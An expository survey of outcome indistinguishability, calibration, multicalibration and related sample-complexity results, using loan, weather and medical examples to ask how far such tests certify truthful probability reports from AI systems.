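# Outcome indistinguishability, multicalibration and omniprediction, and how close they come to defining truthful AI reports

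## Probabilities for single events, and tests that compare them with outcomes

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for judging predicted probabilities. A prediction program assigns each case a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a patient's chance of surviving five years. We can simulate that patient's outcome by flipping a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and recording "survived" on heads, then do the same for every other patient using that patient's own number. The program meets the standard if no test in a stated collection can distinguish the simulated records from the real ones. Dwork, Kim and colleagues borrowed the form of this standard from cryptography in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020).

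Two other definitions from theoretical computer science are closely related. Multicalibration requires probabilities to match observed frequencies inside many overlapping groups at once. Omniprediction requires a single set of probabilities that people with very different stakes can all use to make good decisions. Definitions like these are relevant to AI because a language model can attach a probability to each answer, and readers would like to know how far to trust it.

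### An event that happens once

It is hard to say what a probability of 0.7 means for a single event. A patient either survives five years or dies sooner, and an answer is either right or wrong. Nobody can rerun the patient's life a hundred times and count the survivals, so we can't check the 0.7 directly against a frequency.

If the program knows only the patient's age and the shape of the tumour's boundary, patients fall into a small number of types, and 0.7 can mean that 70% of patients of this type survive. We can check that against hospital records. But Dwork and colleagues point out that modern programs use much richer descriptions, such as a patient's genome-wide risk factors or a borrower's browsing history. When every description is unique, each type has only one member, so the fraction that survives is either 0 or 1.

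One could use coarser groups, but there is more than one sensible way to choose them. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his own failure rate across all his exams, or the failure rate of the other students on the statistics exam. These rates will usually differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it affects medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reports that valid medical methods can give the same person very different risks. Adding detail doesn't solve the problem. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. The more facts about Sam the description includes, the fewer people match it, until only Sam is left.

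Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, does not see this as a problem, arguing that every probability is the output of some prediction method, so there is no single correct number to find. On this view, people should choose the method whose predictions come out right on the sets of cases they care about. This is good advice for choosing a method, but it doesn't give Sam a way to check his own number.

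Dawid lets the forecaster announce any number for each individual, by any method, and then compares the numbers as a group with the outcomes. This comparison doesn't use "true probabilities", so nobody has to settle whether they exist. All the definitions in this family take this approach.

### Notation

A case $x$ might be a patient's file, or a question together with a model's answer. Its outcome $o$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, for example 1 if the answer was correct. A predictor $p$ is a function that gives each case a probability $p(x)$ that its outcome is yes. Nature is this literature's name for the unknown process that produces the real outcomes, and $p^*(x)$ is Nature's probability of yes for case $x$. A simulated outcome $\tilde{o}$ is the result of flipping a coin that gives 1 with probability $p(x)$.

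Nobody observes $p^*$, and it may contain no randomness, since $p^*(x)$ could be 0 or 1 for every case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates this with two worlds. In one, every day has a one-half chance of rain. In the other, God picked a random half of all days before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. If a case is just a date, both worlds produce the same kind of weather record. No amount of data on outcomes can distinguish them, so finding $p^*$ cannot be the standard.

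### Calibration

Calibration is the oldest substitute. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases that get probability $v$, a fraction $v$ turn out yes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid p(x)=v\,]=v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that } p \text{ takes.}$$

Suppose a language model gives each of 100 answers a 0.8 probability of being right. If 80 of them are right, the probability matches the frequency. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident at that score. Even if each answer independently had exactly a 0.8 chance of being right, the number of right answers would typically differ from 80 by about four, so 77 right answers would be little evidence that the model is overconfident.

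The chance of missing a large average error falls fairly quickly as the batch grows. Höltgen considers a pool of predictions that are 0.2 too high on average. In a random sample of 200, the chance that the average error is below 0.05 is at most about one in ten. With 500, it is at most four in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the sample is drawn at random from the pool, which may not hold when the pool includes next year's cases.

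Calibration also makes probabilities useful for decisions. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) consider someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the forecast were the true probability of rain, the best policy would be to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.1. If the forecast is merely calibrated, that policy is still the best of those that use only the forecast.

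A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A predictor that gives 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in deciding which answers to double-check. A better predictor might give 0.9 to 500 of the answers, of which 450 are right, and 0.3 to the other 500, of which 150 are right. It is also calibrated, as is an oracle that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. Nor does calibration determine a single correct probability for each event. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

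Dawid detects uninformative forecasts by checking calibration on subsets of days. Suppose rain falls every second day and a forecaster announces a 50% chance every evening. The forecasts are calibrated over the whole year but not over the odd-numbered days, because it rains on all of those or none. Multicalibration builds on this idea by requiring calibration within every group in a stated collection.

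### Squared error and what it contains

The other standard check is a score for accuracy. Brier, of the U.S. Weather Bureau, proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he noted that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. The Brier score is the average of $(p(x)-o)^2$, and lower is better. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

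The Brier score mixes two things, and a few lines of algebra separate them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Take all the cases that get probability $v$, and let $q_v$ be the fraction of them that turn out yes. Their average squared error is

$$q_v(1-v)^2+(1-q_v)v^2 \;=\; v^2-2vq_v+q_v \;=\; (v-q_v)^2+q_v(1-q_v).$$

Let $w_v$ be the share of all cases that get probability $v$. Adding up over the values gives

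$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_v w_v (v-q_v)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\sum_v w_v\, q_v(1-q_v)}_{\text{remaining variance}}.$$

Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Remaining variance, which statisticians also call refinement, measures how much outcomes vary among cases given the same probability. *Calibeating* (2022), which credits this split to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1972), describes remaining variance as the best score anyone could reach by changing the probability given to each group of cases without regrouping them.

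Here is the split for several predictors on the same 1,000 answers, 600 of them right.

| Probability given | Calibration error | Remaining variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 to every answer | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 to one half, 0.3 to the other | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 to one half, 0.3 to the other | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.155 |
| 1 to right answers, 0 to wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

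The predictor that gives 1.0 and 0.3 is miscalibrated because 50 of the 500 answers to which it gives 1.0 are wrong. It still scores much better than the perfectly calibrated 0.6 because it separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely to be. A calibration figure alone leaves out the part of the score that measures how well a language model's probabilities distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

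*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) further divides remaining variance into irreducible loss, which even the best possible predictor would have, and grouping loss, which comes from giving the same number to cases that really differ. A forecaster who announces 0.5 every day has a remaining variance of 0.25 in both of the rainy worlds. All of it is irreducible loss in the world where each day's chance really is one half, and all of it is grouping loss in the world where God fixed the days in advance. The weather record is the same in both, so nobody can tell from it how much of the 0.25 is chance and how much is ignorance.

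Data let us compare two predictors. If a predictor equaled $p^*$, no other predictor could have a lower expected squared error, and anyone can estimate squared error from outcomes. So, as Roth and colleagues argue, someone who believes the probability is one half every day has to give up that belief if another forecaster has reliably lower error on new days. Outcomes can refute a set of probabilities in this way but cannot prove that it equals $p^*$.

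### Tests with limited computing power

Cryptographers have long faced a similar problem. Many protocols need long strings of random bits, but truly random bits are hard to obtain. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a much longer string, say a million bits. The long string is not truly random, because the generator can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every seed and almost always recognise the generator's output. Nobody has that much power, so cryptographers accept a string that no feasible computation can distinguish from a random one.

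The formal definition uses a distinguisher, an algorithm that receives a string and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on truly random strings and on strings from the generator. If it outputs 1 on 52% of random strings and 55% of generated ones, its advantage is 0.03. An algorithm that ignores its input has advantage 0. Two sources of strings are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length. Whether generators this good exist is an open question, though cryptographers widely assume they do.

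The idea carries over to predictions with little change. The distinguisher $A$ now receives a case with an outcome, either the real one or the simulated one, and its advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,o)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde{o})=1]\bigr|.$$

Suppose a fifth of the questions put to a model are medical, and the predictor gives each medical answer a 0.8 probability of being right, but only half of those answers are right. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when the question is medical and the answer is marked correct will output 1 with probability 0.10 on real outcomes and 0.16 on simulated ones. Its advantage is the difference, 0.06, so it detects the predictor's error.

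Calibration can be described in the same way. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs $(p(x),o)$ and $(p(x),\tilde{o})$ have the same distribution, which means that no test that uses only the stated probability and the outcome has any advantage. The largest advantage any such test can have equals the expected calibration error, the average of $|q_v-v|$, which is the figure engineers most often report.

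Expected calibration error can jump when predictions barely change, which shows why the choice of tests matters. Suppose two cases are equally common, and the outcome is always no in the first and always yes in the second. A predictor that gives both 0.5 has an expected calibration error of 0. If it instead gives the first 0.499 and the second 0.501, the error rises to 0.499, because none of the cases at 0.499 turn out yes and all of those at 0.501 do. The error jumps because of a test that responds differently to 0.499 and 0.501. If the only tests allowed are ones whose response changes gradually with the stated probability, the error stays about as small as the change in the predictions.

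Limits on computing power can hide large errors. Dwork and colleagues imagine that $p^*(x)$ is 1 for half of all cases and 0 for the rest, and that no efficient algorithm can guess which half a case belongs to much better than by tossing a coin. A cipher with a secret key could hide this information. A predictor that gives 0.5 to every case is then off by one half each time, yet no efficient distinguisher has more than a tiny advantage against it. Dwork and colleagues regard 0.5 here as the best understanding of Nature that is computationally feasible. Rothblum points out in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that it is therefore possible to learn an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot refute.

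Suppose an AI system attaches probabilities to its claims, and those probabilities pass every test in some stated class. The tests compare the probabilities with outcomes across many cases. A person who relies on the system wants to know whether its reports are truthful, meaning that they agree with the facts, and perhaps whether they are honest, meaning that they agree with what the system itself believes. How much of either do these tests establish?

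## Calibration inside every group of a stated collection

The errors a test can detect depend on which cases it groups together. Suppose a bank's predictor gives 1,000 loan applicants a 0.7 chance of repaying, and 700 of them do repay. The score is calibrated. But 450 of the 500 applicants in group A repay, compared with 250 of the 500 in group B, so the score is 0.2 too low on average in A and 0.2 too high in B. A bank that lends only to people who score above 0.8 would turn away everyone in A, although 90% of them would have repaid.

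Giving everyone in A a score of 0.9 and everyone in B a score of 0.5 fixes this. With 0.7 for everyone, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. With the new scores, it is 0.09 in A and 0.25 in B, which averages 0.17. Both sets of scores are calibrated over the 1,000 applicants, but only the new ones are calibrated inside A and B.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turned this kind of repair into a definition and an algorithm. Its example is a lender that puts its effort into modelling the communities where it earns most, and gives everyone in a poorer community the same low score. That score can be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole and still keep its creditworthy members from getting loans. Checking calibration by race or sex wouldn't reveal the problem, because the people harmed are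 a smaller group inside the community.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of groups of cases. The groups can overlap, so one person may count as over 60, self-employed and a first-time borrower all at once. A predictor is multiaccurate on $\mathcal{C}$, up to an error $\alpha$, if its average prediction is close to the average true probability in every group:

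$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)-p^*(x)\mid x\in S\,]\,\bigr|\le \alpha \quad\text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

The average of $p^*$ over a large group is close to the fraction of its members whose outcome is yes, so anyone with outcome data can estimate it. The score of 0.7 fails this condition at $\alpha=0.1$ if $\mathcal{C}$ contains A or B.

Multiaccuracy is a weak requirement. Suppose everyone in a group has a one-half chance of repaying, and the predictor gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. It treats people with the same chance as either certain to repay or certain to default, but it still passes because its average prediction is 0.5, as it should be.

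Multicalibration rules this out by checking each score separately inside each group:

$$\bigl|\,v-\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x)\mid x\in S,\ p(x)=v\,]\,\bigr|\le \alpha \quad\text{for every } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } v.$$

The condition must hold for all but at most a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some scores will be too rare within a group for any reasonable sample to check. In practice, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues sort the scores into buckets of width $\lambda$ and skip any bucket that holds less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the group. With $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$, there are ten buckets, and the check skips those with less than 1% of the group, so it leaves out at most 10% of the members. Dwork and colleagues later proved that multicalibration is equivalent to one form of outcome indistinguishability.

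Most recent work on data requirements measures the error differently, weighting each gap by the share of the whole population that it affects:

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_v \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{x\in S,\ p(x)=v\}\,(v-o)\bigr]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If the 1,000 applicants are the whole population, the score of 0.7 has an error of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

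The weighting makes the guarantee weaker for small groups. The scores inside a group can be off, on average, by as much as $\varepsilon$ divided by the group's share of the population. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.1 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 1 for a group that makes up a hundredth, and a limit of 1 is no constraint. Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, makes the same point about multiaccuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead hold every group to the same $\alpha$, but they have to leave out groups below some minimum share $\gamma$ of the population.

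### Why the collection has to be limited

Requiring calibration in every possible group is impractical. One possible group consists of exactly the applicants who go on to repay, and calibration there would force the predictor to give each of them a repayment probability near 1. Only a nearly perfect predictor could meet the requirement, and no realistic sample of past loans would be enough to build one.

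Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a forecast made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives each day a 0.8 chance of rain in the first city and 0.2 in the second. A year later it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could hope for. The mayor of the first city still complains that her two sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the equally sunny days in the other city. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, and it isn't reasonable to blame a forecaster for errors on a group that can be identified only from the outcomes.

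They therefore limit $\mathcal{C}$ to groups that a stated kind of computation can pick out from the data available when the prediction is made. One such class contains every group defined by a combination of four attributes, such as "under 30, self-employed, renting and without a car". With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million of these groups. A richer class, such as the groups that small decision trees can pick out, gives a stronger guarantee. The richest class they consider contains every group that some efficient program could recognise.

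The guarantee still depends on what the data contain. If the bank records only which community applicants live in, no computation can pick out the creditworthy applicants, and giving everyone in a community the same score can satisfy multicalibration. Multicalibration also doesn't correct for unfairness in the outcomes themselves. If low wages caused by past discrimination make a group less likely to repay, a multicalibrated predictor will reproduce the lower rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their definition addresses only the errors that arise when an algorithm learns from the data it is given.

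### Repairing a predictor one patch at a time

Recalibrating each group separately doesn't work when groups overlap. Someone who is both over 60 and self-employed would get two different scores. Raising the scores of everyone over 60 could also spoil the calibration of the self-employed, which may have been fine before. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues keeps a single predictor and patches it repeatedly:

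1. Start by giving every case 0.5, or start from an existing model.
2. Go through the groups in $\mathcal{C}$ and, within each, through the score buckets. Compare the average score in each bucket with the fraction of its cases that turned out yes.
3. If they differ by more than the permitted error, add the difference to the score of every case in that bucket of that group. Cut off any result that falls below 0 or above 1.
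4. Repeat until no sufficiently large bucket in any group has a gap. Then give all cases in the same bucket their average score.

In the loan example, the algorithm finds a gap of +0.2 in group A at score 0.7 and raises those applicants' scores to 0.9. It then finds a gap of −0.2 in group B and lowers those applicants' scores to 0.5.

Since one patch can undo the effect of another, it isn't obvious that the process ever stops. The proof that it does uses squared error. Suppose a patch changes a share $m$ of the population, and let $g$ be the gap there, meaning the average outcome minus the average score. The patch replaces $p$ with $p+g$. The average fall in squared error among the affected cases is

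$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(o-p)^2-(o-p-g)^2\bigr]=2g\,\mathbb{E}[o-p]-g^2=2g^2-g^2=g^2,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[o-p]$ is $g$. Over the whole population, squared error falls by $m g^2$. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 can only lower it further, since every outcome lies in that range. Squared error is at most 1 at the start and can never go below 0. If every patch covers at least a share $m_0$ of the population and closes a gap of at least $\alpha$, there can be at most $1/(m_0\alpha^2)$ patches.

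The two patches in the loan example each cover half the population and close a gap of 0.2, so each lowers squared error by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The error falls from 0.21 to 0.19 and then to 0.17. If $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$ and every group contains at least a tenth of the population, the smallest bucket the algorithm checks is 1% of a tenth, or 0.001 of the population, and each patch lowers squared error by at least 0.00001. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 starts with a squared error of 0.25, so it needs at most 25,000 patches.

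That limit doesn't depend on how many groups are in the collection. Each patch is a short rule of the form "if the case is in this group and its current score is in this bucket, add this much". The finished predictor applies these rules in order, and 25,000 are enough whether the collection has a hundred groups or 63 million.

The calculation assumes exact gaps, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from a sample. If an estimate is off by $e$, the patch lowers squared error by $m(g^2-e^2)$, so it still helps as long as the error is smaller than the gap. Keeping the errors small is hard because the buckets that the algorithm checks later depend on its earlier results from the same data, so a gap may be a quirk of the sample. Drawing new data for every patch would avoid this but would require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse one sample through a differentially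 private procedure, which adds enough noise to each answer that no single record can affect it much. Their bound on the number of outcomes grows as $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$, while the bound for the simplest resampling approach grows as $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^{6}\gamma^{6})$. At $\alpha=\gamma=0.1$, ignoring the logarithm and constants, the first bound is ten million outcomes and the second is a trillion.

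Patching lowers squared error, apart from a small loss due to sorting scores into buckets, whereas many definitions of fairness force a predictor to give up accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any chosen set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best one in the set. This bound is loose unless $\alpha$ is very small. At $\alpha=0.01$ it permits an excess error of nearly 0.06, which is more than the whole gain of 0.04 in the loan example. A more encouraging result is that if multicalibrating a model in the right way changes its predictions a great deal, the new predictions must be substantially more accurate.

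### Finding a gap

The search is the slow part of the algorithm. With 63 million groups and ten buckets, one pass checks 630 million combinations. For richer classes, checking the groups one by one is infeasible.

Searching for a gap means searching for a correlation between group membership and the outcome minus the score. We can label each applicant who scores 0.7 with this difference, which is 0.3 for those who repay and −0.7 for those who default. The labels average zero over all 1,000 applicants, but in group A they average 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2, which is the gap. So the algorithm needs to find a group whose labels average above or below zero.

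Learning theorists already knew this problem as weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner is an algorithm that takes labelled cases and, if membership of some group in the class has at least a certain correlation with the labels, returns a function that also correlates with them, though perhaps less strongly. The learner is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any group explains the labels well, and "weak" because its answer only has to be somewhat better than chance. The function need not describe a group in the class to serve as a patch, because moving the scores a little in the direction it indicates lowers squared error.

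An efficient weak agnostic learner therefore gives an efficient way to learn a multicalibrated predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, so learning a multicalibrated predictor efficiently requires being able to do weak agnostic learning efficiently. Given a fast algorithm for multicalibration, one can look for a correlation in labelled data by training a multicalibrated predictor on the labels and marking each case with the sign of its prediction. If any large enough group in the class correlates with the labels, the marks will too, unless a constant guess already does.

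Weak agnostic learning is hard in general because the correlation may be weak and the number of groups to search enormous. In the previous section's example, a cipher with a secret key determines the outcomes. If the class contains a group for every possible key, finding the group with a gap amounts to breaking the cipher. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

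Kanade notes that even for linear rules, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold, finding the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. Practitioners usually minimise a smoother measure of error instead, but a few extreme cases can make this search miss a good rule. An audit that finds no gap is therefore evidence only about the kinds of gap its search method is good at finding.

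### Settling for less than full multicalibration

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, define a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Each one requires

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,w(p(x))\,(o-p(x))\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

for every group, where $c(x)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and for every weight function $w$ in a stated set. If the only weight function is the constant 1, this is multiaccuracy. Degree-2 multicalibration adds the weight $w(p)=p$, degree 3 adds $p^2$, and so on. Full multicalibration uses weights that pick out one narrow range of scores at a time.

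Degree 2 is enough to detect the error in the predictor that gave 1 and 0 to people who all had a one-half chance. Within that group, the average of $p(x)(o-p(x))$ is half of 1 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.25. More generally, Gopalan and colleagues show that when a degree-2 condition holds exactly, the predictions within a group cannot vary more than the true probabilities do, which rules out this kind of overconfidence.

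A predictor that satisfies degree-2 multicalibration can still be miscalibrated within a group. Suppose equal numbers of a group's members score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the fractions that turn out yes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The gaps are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. They sum to zero, both on their own and when each is multiplied by its score, so the predictor satisfies degree 2 exactly. But someone who relies on a score of 0.5 is badly misled, because only 30% of the members with that score turn out yes.

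The lower degrees save a moderate amount of data for yes-or-no outcomes, and much more when there are many possible outcomes, such as ten diagnoses. In the bounds that Gopalan and colleagues derive for $l$ possible outcomes, the data needed for degree $k$ grow as $1/\alpha^4$, while getting the same guarantee through full multicalibration takes about $1/\alpha^{4(l+1)}$, or $1/\alpha^{44}$ for ten outcomes. These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so they don't prove that full multicalibration requires this much data, but they explain why someone with limited data might choose degree 2.

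### How much data it takes

For yes-or-no outcomes, the minimum amount of data needed remained unknown for almost a decade. Collina and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ observed outcomes are necessary and sufficient, where $\varepsilon$ is the population-weighted error defined above. The result assumes that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the number of groups is at most some power of $1/\varepsilon$, and that the learner only has to succeed two times out of three.

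The exponent is 3 because scores accurate to within $\varepsilon$ need about $1/\varepsilon$ different levels, and estimating the frequency of yes at each level to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes, for a total of about $1/\varepsilon^3$. To prove that no method can do better, Collina and colleagues constructed about $1/\varepsilon$ types of case whose true probabilities rise in small steps. They then chose a fairly small collection of groups for which a multicalibrated predictor has to get nearly all of these probabilities right.

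Plain calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ outcomes, because a predictor that gives every case the overall average is calibrated, and that many outcomes are enough to estimate one average. The same rate is enough for any fixed number of groups. Ten overlapping groups, for instance, divide the population into at most 1,024 parts, and the learner can estimate the average in each. Calibration within every group requires a higher rate only when the number of groups grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

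| Goal or method | Rate | Outcomes at ε = 0.1 | Outcomes at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Best fixed-score method before June 2026 | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Original 2017 algorithm, converted to this error measure | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 10 million | 100 trillion |

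The figures in the table leave out constants and logarithms, so real requirements could be several times larger. An error of 0.1 is also a very loose standard, since the bank's score of 0.7 for everyone has an error of 0.1 and would pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the scores for a group that makes up a tenth of the population can still be off by 0.1 on average. The same accuracy for a group that makes up a hundredth requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, which takes about a billion outcomes.

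The method that Collina and colleagues used to reach the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate produces a randomised predictor, so two identical applicants can get different scores, and the same applicant can get a new score by asking again. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that this makes predictions harder to audit and reproduce.

Drawing a predictor's random scores once and keeping them can destroy its calibration. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common types of case, where the outcome is always no for the first type and always yes for the second. The predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and a score of 2/3 otherwise, and it swaps the two scores for the second type. It is perfectly calibrated, because the second type makes up a third of the cases that score 1/3 and two thirds of those that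 score 2/3. But if one score is drawn for each type and kept, calibration fails. If both types get the same score, that score is off by 1/6, since half of all cases turn out yes. If they get different scores, each score is off by at least 1/3.

Fixing the random scores in advance makes no noticeable difference if no case appears twice, but it can cause trouble when types of case occur often. If a type is very common, the learner can simply estimate how often the outcome occurs in it. Many types fall in between, too common for the fixed draws to average out and too rare for a precise estimate. For each type, Noarov and Roth compute a range of plausible probabilities, which is narrow for common types and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. The learner then chooses random scores only in or near that range. The more common a type is, the less its score can vary, so fixing the draws does little harm.

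With this method they obtain a fixed predictor from about

$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

outcomes, which matches the best possible rate. As before, the cases must be independent draws from one distribution. The formula also shows how cheap extra groups are in terms of data. The natural logarithm of 63 million is about 18, so at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the total rises from about 1 million to 1.18 million. Noarov and Roth apply the same technique to omniprediction. The data requirement grows if the predictor has to report more than one probability per case. For $k$ linked quantities, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound in which the exponent is $k+2$.

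Both methods go through the groups one at a time, so their running time grows with the number of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that cannot check each group and must rely on an error-minimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group in the class that fits them best. An ordinary training algorithm can approximate this oracle, although for some classes the oracle's task is NP-hard.

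Okoroafor measures the richness of a class by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide up in every possible way. His algorithm needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ outcomes and a number of oracle calls polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm can produce fixed scores if a program can put all possible inputs in order. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only about $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=1{,}000$, that is about 11 million outcomes, compared with a billion for the algorithm. Okoroafor proves that every learner restricted to polynomially many oracle calls needs the extra outcomes when $d$ lies between about $1/\varepsilon$ and some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

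He also considers a regulator who receives a finished predictor and wants to measure its multicalibration error. This can be harder than training a new predictor. The regulator has to find the group whose gaps add up to the most across all the scores, and some gaps may be positive and others negative. One way is to try every pattern of signs, which takes about a million oracle calls for a predictor with 20 different scores. Okoroafor proves that for some classes, even when the oracle runs quickly, no efficient method can even approximate the answer unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

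Swap multicalibration is stricter than ordinary multicalibration but easier to check. It lets the regulator pick a different worst group at each score, so checking 20 scores takes only 40 oracle calls. A predictor with a small swap error also has a small ordinary error, but one with a large swap error may or may not meet the ordinary standard.

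## Outcome indistinguishability and four levels of access to the predictor

Outcome indistinguishability specifies which computations a person checking the predictor can run and how much of the predictor they can see, whereas multicalibration starts from a list of groups. The predictor passes if none of those computations can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are the two cases in which the checker sees the least of the predictor.

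### The definition

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the test class, a stated set of distinguishers. Dwork and colleagues call a predictor $p$ outcome indistinguishable, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,o;p)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde{o};p)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}.$$

The left side is $A$'s advantage, the difference between how often it outputs 1 on real outcomes and on simulated ones. No distinguisher in the class may have an advantage above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a distinguisher that outputs 1 on 30% of real outcomes must output 1 on between 29% and 31% of simulated ones. The $p$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access $A$ has to the predictor, which may be none.

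Since the cases come from the same source both times, any advantage has to come from the outcomes. For a given case, the outcome matters only if $A$ would respond differently to yes and to no. Let $\delta_A(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0)$. This is 1 if $A$ outputs 1 only on yes, −1 if it outputs 1 only on no, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. On a real outcome, $A$ outputs 1 with probability $A(x,0)+p^*(x)\,\delta_A(x)$. On a simulated one, the probability is $A(x,0)+p(x)\,\delta_A(x)$. Subtracting and averaging over cases gives

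$$\Pr[A(x,o)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde{o})=1]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*(x)-p(x))\,\delta_A(x)\bigr].$$

So a distinguisher has an advantage to the extent that $\delta_A$ is correlated with the predictor's errors. It does well if it outputs 1 when the outcome is yes where the predictions are too low, and when the outcome is no where they are too high.

The formula is for yes-or-no outcomes, but the idea also applies to outcomes that are numbers, categories or lists of numbers. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for these outcomes when cases arrive one at a time.

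### Why 0.5 can pass when every outcome is certain

In the population described earlier, half of all cases are certain to turn out yes, half are certain to turn out no, and no efficient algorithm can tell which are which. The equation shows why efficient distinguishers have almost no advantage against a prediction of 0.5 for everyone.

Suppose some distinguisher did have an advantage of 0.03. We could then use it to guess which half a case belongs to. We run it on the case twice, once with the outcome set to yes and once with no. If it outputs 1 for only one of those outcomes, we guess the half with that outcome. Otherwise we toss a coin. When every prediction is 0.5, these guesses are right with probability exactly 0.5 plus the advantage, or 53% of the time. (If the advantage is negative, we reverse the guesses.) Guessing takes only about twice as long as running the distinguisher once,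 so an efficient distinguisher with a real advantage would give an efficient way to identify the halves, which we assumed doesn't exist.

The reverse also holds. Suppose someone can guess outcomes correctly 53% of the time when the predictor gives a probability of one half. They can then output 1 whenever the outcome matches their guess, which happens for 53% of real outcomes and 50% of simulated ones.

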